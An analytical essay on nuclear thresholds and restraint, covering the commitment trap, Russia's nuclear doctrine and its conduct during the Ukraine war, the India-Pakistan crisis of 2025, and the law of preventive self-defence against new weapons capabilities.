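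Sagan's main historical example is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 President John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba, but he did not specify what he would do. When American intelligence found the missiles in October, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said in September that he didn't care. Since he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks, so he felt bound by his threat even though it had been quite vague.

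Officials can also make a vague threat more definite than the president intended. In March 1998 General Eugene Habiger, then commander of American strategic nuclear forces, told reporters that "nuclear weapons will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction. The policy was to leave this open. Sagan argues that such slips matter because a president may think foreign governments now regard him as committed to nuclear retaliation.

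He also warns that hints of nuclear attack can push an enemy into dangerous preparations. Saddam seems to have given a special missile unit permission to launch chemical and biological weapons if a nuclear attack destroyed Baghdad. On 28 January 1991 American aircraft bombed an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments asked Washington whether it had been nuclear. An Iraqi officer with launch authority might have assumed it was and launched without checking.

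Sagan's remedy is for American leaders to explicitly promise "certain, swift, and devastating" conventional retaliation for any chemical or biological attack. He admits this gives up some deterrence. But the attack most likely to bring a nuclear response is a biological one that kills thousands of people in a city, and he thinks an enemy would fear nuclear retaliation for that whatever American officials had said.

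### Do vague threats really bind leaders?

Susan Martin, another political scientist, challenged Sagan's reasoning in 2001. She argued that a country damages its reputation if it fails to punish an attack, but not if it uses conventional weapons instead of nuclear ones to do so. In his half of the exchange, *Responding to Chemical and Biological Threats*, Sagan maintained that even vague nuclear threats put a president's reputation at stake. Palkki also questions why an ambiguous threat should commit anyone to anything.

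In 2023 political scientists published an experiment that tested the trap on 1,001 American adults. The participants read about a fictional President Smith, who learns that North Korea is preparing a chemical attack. Smith makes no threat in one version, promises an "overwhelming and devastating" response with all military options on the table in another, and threatens to use the American nuclear arsenal in a third. North Korea then attacks Okinawa with chemical weapons, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. Smith responds with either nuclear or conventional weapons, and the participants rate how he handled the crisis.

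When Smith made the vague threat and then used conventional weapons, his approval did not differ significantly from his approval when he made no threat (p = 0.627). When he explicitly threatened nuclear use and then used conventional weapons, his approval was significantly lower than after the vague threat (p < 0.001). After a vague threat, participants liked a nuclear response less than a conventional one. Neither kind of threat made them more likely to want nuclear weapons used.

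To check whether participants had missed the hint in the vague version, the researchers surveyed another 151 people, who thought nuclear use only slightly more likely after the explicit threat than after the vague one. The difference was not statistically significant. So people seem to have understood the hint but not treated it as a promise.

This is good evidence that American public opinion doesn't force presidents to carry out their threats, at least when the threats are vague. It also supports Fearon's view that abandoning an explicit threat brings a larger penalty, which should make explicit threats more believable. But Sagan's argument is mostly about what presidents believe. Kennedy worried about how the Soviet Union and American allies would judge him, and he could have felt trapped even if voters would have forgiven him. The researchers accept that leaders may fear a penalty that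 the public would not impose.

*Credible Threats* (2025), a laboratory experiment on bargaining, gives Sagan's mechanism some support. Only some participants could send a message to the other side. Threats deterred the other side from taking advantage, but they also led to more punishment, even though punishing was costly. The experiment compared communication with silence, not vague threats with clear ones, and laboratory bargaining is very different from a decision about nuclear war.

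Other researchers have tested what happens when a leader gives up the freedom to back down. They asked British members of parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia, backed by nuclear threats. In some versions, an automated system would carry out the threat and no human could reconsider. Participants found the automated threats somewhat more credible or effective, though the results were not consistent across the three studies. An automated threat is the opposite of calculated ambiguity, and few governments would want to be bound by one in a crisis.

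The two approaches are hard to compare directly from history because governments seldom make explicit nuclear threats. *Standoffs*, a study of nuclear weapons in crisis bargaining, finds that states have rarely made them when demanding that an adversary do something. Vague threats are much more common, but they can lose their effect when a government repeats them. Media reports credited Russian leaders with 135 nuclear threats between February 2022 and the end of 2024, but Perkovich judges that most were frightening talk or symbolic gestures, with no change in the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces. He makes an exception for late September and early October 2022, when there were signs that Russian commanders were preparing for possible nuclear use. A foreign government that had learned to ignore the other threats might have ignored the ones from those weeks too.

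## What happened when a threshold seemed to have been crossed?

Since 2022, Ukraine has retaken land that Russia claims, occupied part of a Russian region and attacked Russia's nuclear bombers. India has struck Pakistani airbases. One could argue that each of these actions crossed a declared nuclear threshold, but neither Russia nor Pakistan used nuclear weapons.

### Russia's retreats in autumn 2022

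In September 2022, Ukraine routed the Russian army in the Kharkiv region. On 21 September Putin announced a partial mobilisation and said that if anyone threatened Russia's territorial integrity, "we will certainly make use of all weapon systems available to us". He added that this was not a bluff. On 30 September he signed treaties annexing four Ukrainian regions, large parts of which Ukraine still held, and promised to defend them with all of Russia's forces and resources.

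Ukraine kept advancing into the annexed regions, which Russia now considered its own territory. It took the town of Lyman the next day. On 9 November Russia announced its withdrawal from the city of Kherson, the only regional capital it had captured since the invasion.

When Ukraine retook Kherson that autumn, it crossed the threshold Putin had set in his speech but not the one in Russia's written policy. The policy, which dated from 2020, allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened the state's existence, and losing Kherson did not. In the speech, Putin lowered the threshold to a threat to Russia's territorial integrity, which the Arms Control Association noted at the time went beyond the published conditions.

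American officials took the danger seriously. In mid-October an intelligence assessment reported that some senior Russian officials, not including Putin, had discussed using tactical nuclear weapons. Officials in Washington disagreed about whether the discussions showed real intent. Kühn (2026), in *What We Know And What We Don't Know About The Fall Crisis*, gives the American estimate of the likelihood of nuclear use as "fifty percent or higher". Perkovich reports it as up to 50 per cent if Russian lines failed dramatically and Russia's control of Crimea was in doubt, neither of which happened.

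The Biden administration privately warned Moscow of "catastrophic consequences", and the CIA director, William Burns, met Naryshkin in Ankara on 14 November. Chinese and Indian leaders are also believed to have urged Putin to hold back, according to CSIS's *Why Russia Is Changing Its Nuclear Doctrine Now*. Putin had already softened his tone on 27 October, when he insisted that Russia had "never said anything proactively" about using nuclear weapons.

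Nobody outside the Kremlin knows which of these pressures mattered, if any did. In *The Fall Crisis of 2022*, Kühn (2025) reviewed the main theories of why states don't use nuclear weapons and concluded that, without verifiable evidence, each can explain the episode to some degree.

### Kursk and the American missiles

On 6 August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and held part of it until the following spring. The 2020 policy, still in force, allowed first use if a conventional attack endangered the existence of the Russian state, and the incursion did not. It came much closer to meeting a criterion in the leaked military files, which allowed first use after the defeat of the units securing a border area. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, so either it had dropped that criterion by 2024 or the criterion was never automatic.

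Putin called the incursion a provocation and had his security service run the response as a counter-terrorist operation. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, observes that he became more cautious with nuclear threats that August, after two years in which the threats had grown as his conventional forces weakened. Loud threats would have drawn attention to a foreign occupation he was trying to play down.

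Ukrainian troops were still in Kursk when Putin signed the new policy in November, with its clause on critical threats to territorial integrity. He could have claimed that their presence was already such a threat, but he didn't. The Carnegie Endowment predicted that the ambiguity would encourage Russia's enemies to find out how many kilometres they could seize before Moscow considered the threat "critical". According to the Russian news site Pronedra, the Russian colonel Andrei Pinchuk argues that the fighting in Kursk gave Moscow grounds to consider nuclear use. But Putin said in an interview published in May 2025 that there had been no need to use nuclear weapons.

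On the day Putin signed the new policy, Ukraine fired American ATACMS missiles at an arms depot in the Bryansk region. ATACMS are ballistic missiles, so the attack met the literal wording of condition (a), which requires only reliable data that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia. Paragraph 11 also let Moscow treat the United States as a joint attacker. Kimball recalls that Russia had warned beforehand that American permission for such strikes would change the nature of the war.

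Russia responded on 21 November by firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads, but the warheads used were reportedly conventional, according to the Washington Examiner's *Putin's nuclear brinkmanship and Potemkin's village*. Moscow notified Washington shortly beforehand, which reduced the risk that American officers would mistake the launch for a nuclear attack. Putin then claimed a right to strike military sites in countries that let Ukraine use their weapons against Russia, but he struck none. His restraint supports PISM's view that condition (a) is really about a major attack on Russia's nuclear arsenal and leadership.

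### The attack on the bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched more than a hundred small drones, which its security service had smuggled into Russia and hidden in lorries. The drones hit strategic bombers at several airbases, one of them in Siberia. Ukraine said it had struck 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and perhaps half of those destroyed.

The most relevant clause is condition (c), which covers critical infrastructure whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. Bomber bases plausibly count as critical, but the attack was far from disrupting a response, because Russia could still have retaliated against any country with its other missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists more than 300 land-based missiles, which can carry 1,092 warheads, and submarine missiles with another 928.

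Condition (e), on massed air attack, did not apply either, because it requires the drones to cross the Russian border, and these took off inside Russia. Oddly, Ukraine could damage part of Russia's nuclear force without meeting the condition, while a swarm of similar drones from across the border might meet it before doing any damage.

Putin told Trump by telephone that he would have to respond to the attack on part of Russia's nuclear force, and Russia bombarded Ukrainian cities with conventional missiles and drones. He seems to have said little about nuclear weapons. In *Putin returns to brinksmanship after new US sanctions*, Baev (2025) wrote in October that Putin had refrained from nuclear brinkmanship for about half a year, a period that includes the attack. Putin therefore talked less about nuclear weapons over this attack than he had over Western permission to fire missiles.

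### The strikes of 2026

*Reading Russia's Nuclear Threats* (Stulberg, 2026) reports that Ukraine has continued to hit targets deep inside Russia, in a campaign its officials call "long-range sanctions". A key bridge linking Crimea to Russia was also crippled by the time Putin travelled to Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

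Trenin believes a massed air attack is sufficient grounds for nuclear use by itself. If so, Ukraine has probably given Russia such grounds many times. As early as March 2025, Russia's defence ministry said it had shot down 337 Ukrainian drones in a single night. Moscow has never announced that any of these raids met condition (e), which fits the narrower reading that a raid must also pose a critical threat to sovereignty or territory.

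Putin has meanwhile directed his warnings at NATO. According to Reuters' *Putin Says World Is Living Through a Dangerous Moment* (2026), he said on 1 October 2026 that a direct attack on Russia, meaning Kaliningrad "and perhaps other territories as well", would immediately raise the question of using every weapon Russia has. Ukraine had been attacking Russia directly for years by then, so he must have meant an attack by a NATO country. In November, Medvedev went further than anything Putin has said, claiming that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations permitting a strike.

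### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India opened the conflict on the night of 6–7 May by striking what it described as terrorist infrastructure at nine sites in Pakistan's Punjab province and Pakistani-held Kashmir. Over the next three days, the countries attacked each other with drones and missiles. On 10 May, India hit several Pakistani airbases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which oversees Pakistan's nuclear arsenal.

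India took no Pakistani territory, so it did not come close to Kidwai's first threshold. The airbase strikes brought it closer to the second, the destruction of a large part of the army or air force, but damage to runways and hangars falls far short of that. Kidwai's list, unlike North Korea's law, has no separate item for attacks on nuclear command. Striking near the nuclear headquarters was still probably the most dangerous step, because Pakistani officers could not be sure what India would hit next.

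On the morning of 10 May, Pakistan's military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. The announcement may have been a nuclear signal meant to alarm Washington as much as Delhi. Within hours, the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, denied that any meeting had taken place or was scheduled. A ceasefire began that afternoon.

Trump said he had stopped "a nuclear conflict". Perkovich is much less alarmed, citing work by Pakistani and Indian analysts who concluded that neither country made a nuclear threat or thought the other had.

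Pakistani specialists still disagree about whether deterrence worked. Kazmi, writing in June 2026, rejects the claims that nuclear deterrence worked only partially, that full-spectrum deterrence belongs to an earlier era, that better conventional forces should reduce the role of nuclear weapons, and that ambiguity has become a liability. He argues that the absence of nuclear threats does not mean deterrence was absent, and that the limited escalation "proves that deterrence operated".

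The crisis doesn't prove that Pakistan's nuclear weapons prevented a general war. India described its first strikes as measured and non-escalatory, so it may never have wanted one. Kazmi could reply that India kept its aims small because it feared those weapons, which is plausible but hard to test. His argument is weakest on the limited strikes. The Stimson Center's *25 Years After Kargil* (2024) argued that Pakistan's nuclear weapons could deter a large invasion but not air strikes, drones or cyberattacks. A year later India used air strikes and drones. Kazmi himself credits Pakistan's conventional forces with restoring the balance "below the nuclear ceiling", which comes close to admitting that the nuclear weapons worked only partly.

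### Did the doctrine hold Russia back?

Podvig (2026) argues in *The limits of nuclear threats* that Russia's own doctrine and foreign pressure limited how far it could use nuclear threats. When other countries condemned its threats in early 2022, Russian officials denied any plan to use nuclear weapons and pointed to the conditions in the doctrine. Those conditions were strict, so critics could judge later threats against them.

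Russia then had to argue that losing in Ukraine would endanger its existence. Podvig thinks this was never credible, because Russia had started the war and could avoid defeat by withdrawing. He sees the annexations as an attempt to strengthen the argument by making any loss of the annexed land count as a loss of Russian territory. This failed because even Russia's friends did not recognise the annexations. In his view, the addition of territorial integrity to the policy in 2024 shows that Moscow knew how weak its case had been.

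Podvig describes growing pressure from abroad, which ended with the G20 summit in Bali in November 2022. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, declared that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible." He adds that Russia felt compelled to affirm that its doctrine does not permit "expansive interpretation".

Russia's Foreign Ministry made that statement on 2 November, two weeks before Bali, as TASS's *Russia strictly adheres to principle of inadmissibility of nuclear war* shows, so it cannot have been a response to the declaration, though it may well have been a response to the earlier pressure. The ministry said that Russia could use nuclear weapons "exclusively" after an attack with weapons of mass destruction or a conventional attack that threatened the state's existence. A Russian diplomat later repeated to the UN General Assembly that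 the doctrine "does not allow any broad interpretation", TASS reports. But Lavrov, the foreign minister, dismissed the Bali text as "politicized".

Podvig explains persuasively how the doctrine shaped the argument over Russia's threats, but it is harder to show that the doctrine shaped Putin's decisions. It also constrained Russia only as long as Moscow accepted it, and Moscow loosened the rule two years later. Podvig's conclusion that the episode showed nuclear weapons to be "essentially unusable" goes too far. The episode showed that Russia could not easily justify using them to keep conquered land, but it offers little evidence about a war in which Russia faced invasion.

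Putin endorsed another statement of principle in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, when he joined Trump and Xi in rejecting nuclear war. In their four-point declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. According to Reuters, they set no timetable and did not mention the war in Ukraine, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

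The statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" dates from 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on it, as Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. Russia and the other four nuclear powers recognised by the NPT repeated it on 3 January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, but it did not prevent the nuclear threats that followed. It also leaves every declared threshold in place, because a government can believe that nobody wins a nuclear war and still threaten to start one if it is about to lose everything.

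### Unmet conditions, permissions or bluffs?

The simplest explanation for the restraint is that nobody had really crossed a threshold. This fits the more serious conditions well. Russia's existence was not at stake at Kherson or in Kursk, its missiles survived the attack on the bombers, and Pakistan kept its territory and most of its forces. Another memo from PONARS Eurasia also concludes that Western countries had probably not crossed Russia's red lines. But the explanation fails for the threat in Putin's September 2022 speech, and it is weak for condition (a), because the ATACMS strike met that condition's literal wording.

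A better explanation for Russia's restraint after those missiles is that its conditions permit nuclear use without committing Russia to it, as the 2024 policy words them. Putin also spoke of nuclear weapons as an option he had chosen not to use when he said there had been "no need" for them. This explanation fits every case, but it would fit equally well if he had used them, so it explains why he could hold back but not why he did.

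Many observers call the threats bluffs. Desyatnikov (2026) argues in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* that the threats restricted American military aid under Biden, but that by late October 2025 everyone could see they were hollow. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service also considers them intimidation, though it acknowledges that they have led many countries to set "red lines" for themselves. Putin's promise to defend the annexed regions with every available weapon looks like a bluff, because he did not carry it out when he lost Kherson.

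The absence of a nuclear strike does not show that all the threats were bluffs, since a bluff is a threat its maker does not intend to carry out. Burns has said he thought the risk in autumn 2022 was real. The threats may also have partly worked. If Western governments responded by withholding weapons that might have caused a Russian collapse, they helped prevent a situation in which Putin would have had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Re: Russia (2024), an analytical website, interprets his statements during military setbacks as warnings that he will not accept an outright defeat of his army. Those warnings are untested because Ukraine has not yet inflicted such a defeat.

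These explanations can all be true. Most of the restraint came from conditions not being met. In the cases where an attack did meet a clause on paper, the wording allowed a nuclear response but didn't require one. Some of what Putin said about annexed land was a bluff.

### What restraint cannot show about graver cases

In all of these cases the leader had a better option than a nuclear strike and did not have to choose between using nuclear weapons and losing his country or his power. Putin could withdraw his troops from Kherson, retake Kursk with conventional forces and answer the bomber attack with ordinary missiles. Pakistan could retaliate conventionally and accept a ceasefire after four days.

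The American estimate for 2022 concerned such a choice. *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* (2026), from the anonymous newsletter National Security Desk, argues that Kherson was never a sufficient test of that estimate, because about 30,000 Russian troops escaped across the Dnipro before Ukraine could encircle them. The source is weak, but the logic is sound. If an official estimates a 50 per cent chance of nuclear use after a collapse, and no collapse follows, the lack of nuclear use is no evidence that the estimate was too high.

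An observer can learn little from mild cases, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Putin would never use nuclear weapons first and that he would do so if his regime were about to fall. The first kind of leader would hold back in every milder crisis, and the second in 99 per cent of them. After the five Russian episodes described here, the observer should lower the probability of the second kind only from 50 per cent to about 49.

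Stulberg also warns that repeated attacks on Russia's strategic forces might eventually make a preventive nuclear strike on a non-nuclear enemy seem worth the risk, even though no single attack would. That could happen sooner if the enemy takes each quiet response as permission for a slightly larger attack. Kazmi similarly worries that Indian planners could test Pakistan's thresholds if they believe Pakistan is bluffing.

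## Can a new capability meet a threshold before any attack?

A weapon that nobody has used meets none of Russia's published conditions for nuclear use, though Russia treats many such weapons as risks. International law similarly lets a state defend itself against an armed attack, and perhaps an imminent one, but not against a rival's growing strength. Governments have still bombed rivals over their weapons programmes, but they used conventional weapons against states that had no nuclear weapons.

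### Russia's two lists

Paragraph 15 of Russia's 2024 policy, in the Russian Foreign Ministry's translation, lists ten "military risks" that nuclear deterrence is meant to neutralise. Eight require no action against Russia. A potential adversary can create such a risk by possessing nuclear weapons, by deploying missile defences, hypersonic missiles or directed-energy weapons such as lasers, or by holding a large exercise near the border. The other two are attempts to isolate part of Russia and actions aimed at destroying hazardous sites.

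Item (d) applies earliest, because it covers developing a weapon as well as deploying it. The official translation lists missile defences, anti-satellite weapons and "strike systems in space". In the Russian original, which the Russia Maritime Studies Institute prints beside its own translation, "in space" applies to all three. A research programme for orbital interceptors could therefore count as a risk under (d), but a ground-based interceptor would count only under (b), once an adversary had it.

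The document sets out its conditions for nuclear use separately, in paragraph 19, and all five require a hostile act. Even conditions (a) and (e), which cover ballistic missiles and massed air attack, apply only after a launch.

Under paragraph 12, deterrence aims to convince an adversary that retaliation will follow aggression. Russia therefore neutralises the risk from a new missile by threatening nuclear use only if the adversary attacks, which makes the missile too dangerous to fire but doesn't stop the adversary from building it.

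In Russian doctrine, a military risk has to become a military threat before it could lead to nuclear use. RSI's *Russian Military Doctrine Primer* (2022), an American guide, defines a military risk as a situation that could lead to a military threat under certain conditions. It defines a military threat as a situation with a real possibility of armed conflict, in which a state or an armed group is highly ready to use force. The Russian Federation's military doctrine contains the same definitions.

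Suppose the United States put interceptors in orbit that could shoot down Russian missiles:

1. The interceptors would be a risk under item (d). Russia could respond by building more warheads, testing new missiles or issuing warnings.
2. A crisis might then break out in the Baltic, with American forces mobilising for war. The risk would have become a threat of aggression. Under paragraph 21 the Russian president could tell other governments that Russia was ready to use nuclear weapons.
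3. If American forces then disabled Russia's early-warning satellites, that could meet condition (c), because Russia needs the satellites to respond to a nuclear attack. Only now would the policy allow nuclear use.

The interceptors matter at every stage because they make an attack on Russia more attractive and more frightening. But stage 3 depends on what American forces do, and a cyberattack could have disabled the satellites even with no interceptors in orbit.

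The policy does not specify who decides, in the second stage, that a risk has become a threat, or what evidence that decision requires. Officials can also skip this stage, as Medvedev did when he threatened a pre-emptive strike if Western governments gave Kyiv nuclear weapons, which count only as a risk under item (e).

The Carnegie Endowment noted that Russia's published 2014 military doctrine contained no clause on preventive nuclear strikes, although a serving general's earlier remarks had led some observers to expect one. The classified part of the doctrine might be more permissive.

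### What self-defence allows

The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, a state must wait until the attack has begun.

Many lawyers accept that a state may act in self-defence before it is attacked, a view they draw from the *Caroline* dispute. In 1837 British forces crossed into American territory and destroyed the *Caroline*, a small steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied in 1841 that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Webster wanted to limit self-defence, but lawyers now often cite him to justify acting first.

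There are three positions on when a state may use force. The strictest permits it only after an attack has begun. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, refers to "an actual armed attack", though it also considers whether one was imminent. The middle position also permits pre-emption, which lawyers call anticipatory self-defence, and the loosest permits prevention as well.

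Many governments support the middle position, and few support the loosest. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, whose author helped draft American letters to the UN on the use of force, notes that the United States accepts anticipatory self-defence but had never adopted preventive self-defence. Even when it invaded Iraq in 2003, the United States formally argued that Iraq had broken the terms of a Security Council ceasefire resolution.

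The harder dispute is over the word "imminent". In *Principles Relevant to the Scope of a State's Right of Self-Defense* (2012), Daniel Bethlehem, formerly the British Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, proposed a flexible test for attacks by armed groups such as al-Qaeda. He would weigh how probable an attack is, how much harm it would do, whether it belongs to a continuing series, and whether the defender is likely to get another good chance to stop it. An article in JUSTICE, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, likewise argues that immediacy need not refer to one specifically identified attack.

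A government worried about a rival's new weapon could use the factor about whether there will be another chance to act to argue that it must strike before the weapon is finished. But Bethlehem was writing about groups that had already attacked and were hiding while they planned more attacks. A rival state with a new weapon may never have attacked and may have no plan to.

Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Force is not necessary if negotiation, protection against sabotage or a stronger defence would remove the danger. This test is hard to meet when a weapon is years from completion, because the defender has time to try alternatives.

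### What the court left open in 1996

The leading legal authority on nuclear use is the advisory opinion that Medvedev cited, the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The UN General Assembly had requested it, and it is not binding. The judges voted separately on each part of the answer:

| Finding | Vote |
|---|---|
| No law bans nuclear weapons completely | 11–3 |
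| Nuclear use that fails to meet Article 51 is unlawful | Unanimous |
| Nuclear use would generally break the law of armed conflict, but the court cannot decide about "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival is at stake | 7–7, carried by the president's casting vote |

Three of the seven judges who opposed the last finding had also voted against the first. They thought the law already banned nuclear weapons, so they were not seeking a more permissive answer.

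The International Court of Justice (1996) opinion gives little support to a leader who claims that a rival's new weapon threatens his state's survival and so leaves him free to act. The exception it left open is a case of self-defence. The opinion links a state's right to survival to self-defence "in accordance with Article 51", and its unanimous finding requires any nuclear use to comply with that article. Without an armed attack, or at least an imminent one, the leader's case would fail that requirement, and the question that divided the judges would not arise.

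The wording also refers to circumstances of self-defence in which a state's survival "would be at stake". A forecast that a rival could destroy the state in three years describes a possible future threat to its survival, which the state can still prevent by other means.

Some governments had also argued to the court that merely having nuclear weapons was an unlawful threat of force. The court did not accept this as a general rule, holding that it depends on how the owner means to use the weapons and whether that use would be lawful. If owning the most destructive weapons in existence is not automatically even a threat, it is hard to see how owning a new non-nuclear weapon could be an armed attack.

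The court also said that threatening force is illegal whenever using it would be. It gave the example of threatening force to make another state follow, or not follow, "certain political or economic paths". A nuclear threat meant to make a rival close a research programme would be close to that example, unless the programme was part of an attack.

Even a nuclear strike in lawful self-defence would have to comply with the rest of the law of war, including the ban on attacking civilians. Britain argued that a small nuclear weapon fired at warships on the high seas might kill few civilians. The court replied that no government defending such limited use had specified the circumstances that would justify it or shown that it would not escalate. A strike on a laboratory or factory in a city would be much harder to justify legally than one on a warship at sea.

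### Weapons programmes that rivals treated as threats

In practice, states have sometimes attacked a capability before anyone used it, and sometimes considered it and held back.

| Case | Force used or considered | Could the target retaliate with nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 1963–64 | Considered sabotage, air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon; used none | No |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Raised an attack on nuclear sites; did not carry it out | Yes, on a small scale |
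| Moscow and American missile defence, since 1983 | Built new weapons; threatened a pre-emptive attack in 2012 | Yes |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Conventional air strike | No |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Conventional air and missile strikes | No |

**China's bomb.** In April 1963 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the defence secretary a list of ways to stop China from building its first nuclear weapon. The options ranged from sabotage and a blockade to conventional air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. In July President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest, about Soviet or American action. A State Department study in 1964 argued that a Chinese bomb would change little because China would remain highly vulnerable to American retaliation.

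In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers rejected an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear sites and preferred to let China test its bomb, which it did a month later. They agreed to look closely at striking the sites if the United States were already at war with China for some other reason.

The Soviet Union faced a more dangerous choice in 1969, after its troops fought Chinese troops over an island in the Ussuri river. China had tested a thermonuclear bomb two years earlier, and its few bombers and missiles could probably have reached cities in the Soviet Far East. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities. American officials expressed concern publicly and privately.

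A Soviet official who later defected wrote that the defence minister favoured a massive nuclear attack. Historians disagree about whether Moscow seriously considered any attack or only wanted to frighten Beijing into negotiating. Border talks began in October. This is the closest known precedent for nuclear use against a rival's capability, but it arose from border fighting, and China already had the weapons.

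Missile defence is the nearest precedent for a new technology that threatens to disarm a nuclear power, because a working shield could have taken away Moscow's ability to retaliate. When President Reagan announced his plan for one in March 1983, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov accused him of trying to disarm the Soviet Union. The Soviet government responded by protesting, negotiating and working on countermeasures. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev tried to get Reagan to confine the research to laboratories for ten years, and Reagan refused.

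In 2002 the United States withdrew from the treaty that limited missile defences, and Russia abandoned an arms control treaty the next day. In May 2012 General Nikolai Makarov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, said Russia might attack American missile defence sites in Europe pre-emptively if the situation got worse. The United States opened a site in Romania in 2016 and another in Poland in 2024, and Russia attacked neither. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to get past such defences.

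Russia had time for this approach because the shield was never good enough to stop a large attack, and a country with thousands of warheads can add more or build decoys. The case therefore shows how Moscow responds to a gradual threat to its arsenal, but is weaker evidence of how it would respond to a sudden one.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad, before Iraq had loaded it with nuclear fuel. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make a bomb, and wanted to strike before bombing it could spread radioactive material. A speaker at the UN Security Council noted that the dispute was over Israel's claim of self-defence, not the facts.

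The council rejected that claim in *Resolution 487* (1981), which condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter. The United States joined the unanimous vote. Just Security quotes the American view that a state's capacity to injure or even destroy another "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force".

Defenders of the raid mostly avoided claiming that capability alone justified it. The Christian Science Monitor's *A legal defense of the Israeli raid* argued that Iraq had chosen to remain at war with Israel, which made the reactor a legitimate target in an existing conflict. *Israel's Air Strike Upon the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor*, an article in an American law journal, compared the raid to a limited humanitarian intervention, because Israel wanted to destroy the reactor and did not seek to take Iraq's territory or end its independence. That argument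 would excuse many other bombings with such limited aims.

**Iran.** Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The US Mission to the United Nations (2025) wrote in a letter of 27 June that the aim was to destroy Iran's ability to enrich uranium and stop it from "obtaining and using a nuclear weapon". It called the danger from a "potential nuclear device" existential but did not call an attack imminent. Instead, it based its case on the defence of Israel and four decades of Iranian hostility. In a reply circulated by the United Nations (2025), Iran dismissed the American case as speculation about its future intentions.

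On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, starting a much wider war. The US Mission to the United Nations (2026), in its letter of 10 March, described the campaign as the latest stage of an "ongoing international armed conflict". The Mission used the word "imminence" but argued that any analysis of it must consider decades of Iranian conduct, going back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979.

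A Just Security article objects that the first argument confuses two bodies of law. Whether a war is under way determines which rules soldiers must follow, but not whether a government was entitled to resume fighting. The 2025 fighting had ended in a ceasefire eight months earlier. On imminence, the article cites the head of the American counterterrorism centre, who wrote in his resignation letter that Iran "posed no imminent threat", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who said shortly before the war that Iran was not then enriching uranium.

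The legality of the February strikes on Iran is disputed. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *Legal Position* (2026) calls them lawful pre-emptive self-defence, and *State Department Belatedly Issues Memo Regarding Attack on Iran* (Zagaris, 2026) reports that the department's legal adviser issued a memorandum in April justifying the war. The lawyers Corn and Kittrie argue that Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict when Israel attacked, but an article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law disputes this. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) argues that the American and Israeli case needs a preventive doctrine that the UN Charter has never accommodated. L'Orient Today's *At the UN, Tehran condemns strikes on Iran* reports that Iran's UN ambassador also rejected both "preventive attack" and "imminent threat" as justifications.

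The critics have the better legal argument, since neither American letter identifies an imminent Iranian attack. But the letters are evidence that powerful governments will stretch self-defence to cover a capability they want to attack. Other states could now copy the reasoning. A Russian lawyer trying to justify a strike on a NATO missile site could take most of the argument from the letter of March 2026: an existing conflict, a long record of hostility and a weapon too dangerous to leave in the wrong hands.

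In these cases, states attacked a capability only when the target had no nuclear weapons. Fear of nuclear retaliation is a likely reason, but there are very few cases, and the attackers of Iraq and Iran also had air forces strong enough to carry out the attacks with conventional bombs. No state used a nuclear weapon. Officials are known or said to have favoured nuclear options only against China, whose nuclear sites were deep inside a huge country.

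### When is a capability "imminent"?

A missile in flight will do harm unless something stops it, while a new weapon in a hangar will do harm only if somebody decides to use it. So "imminent" could refer to three different points in the development and use of a new capability.

Suppose State B is building a weapon that could destroy all of State A's nuclear forces within minutes. B will finish it in two years. A could bomb the factory now, but in six months B will move the work underground, beyond the reach of A's bombs.

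- **A's last good chance to attack** is six months away.
- **B's completion of the weapon** is two years away.
- **B's use of the weapon** may be a day away after that, or may never come.

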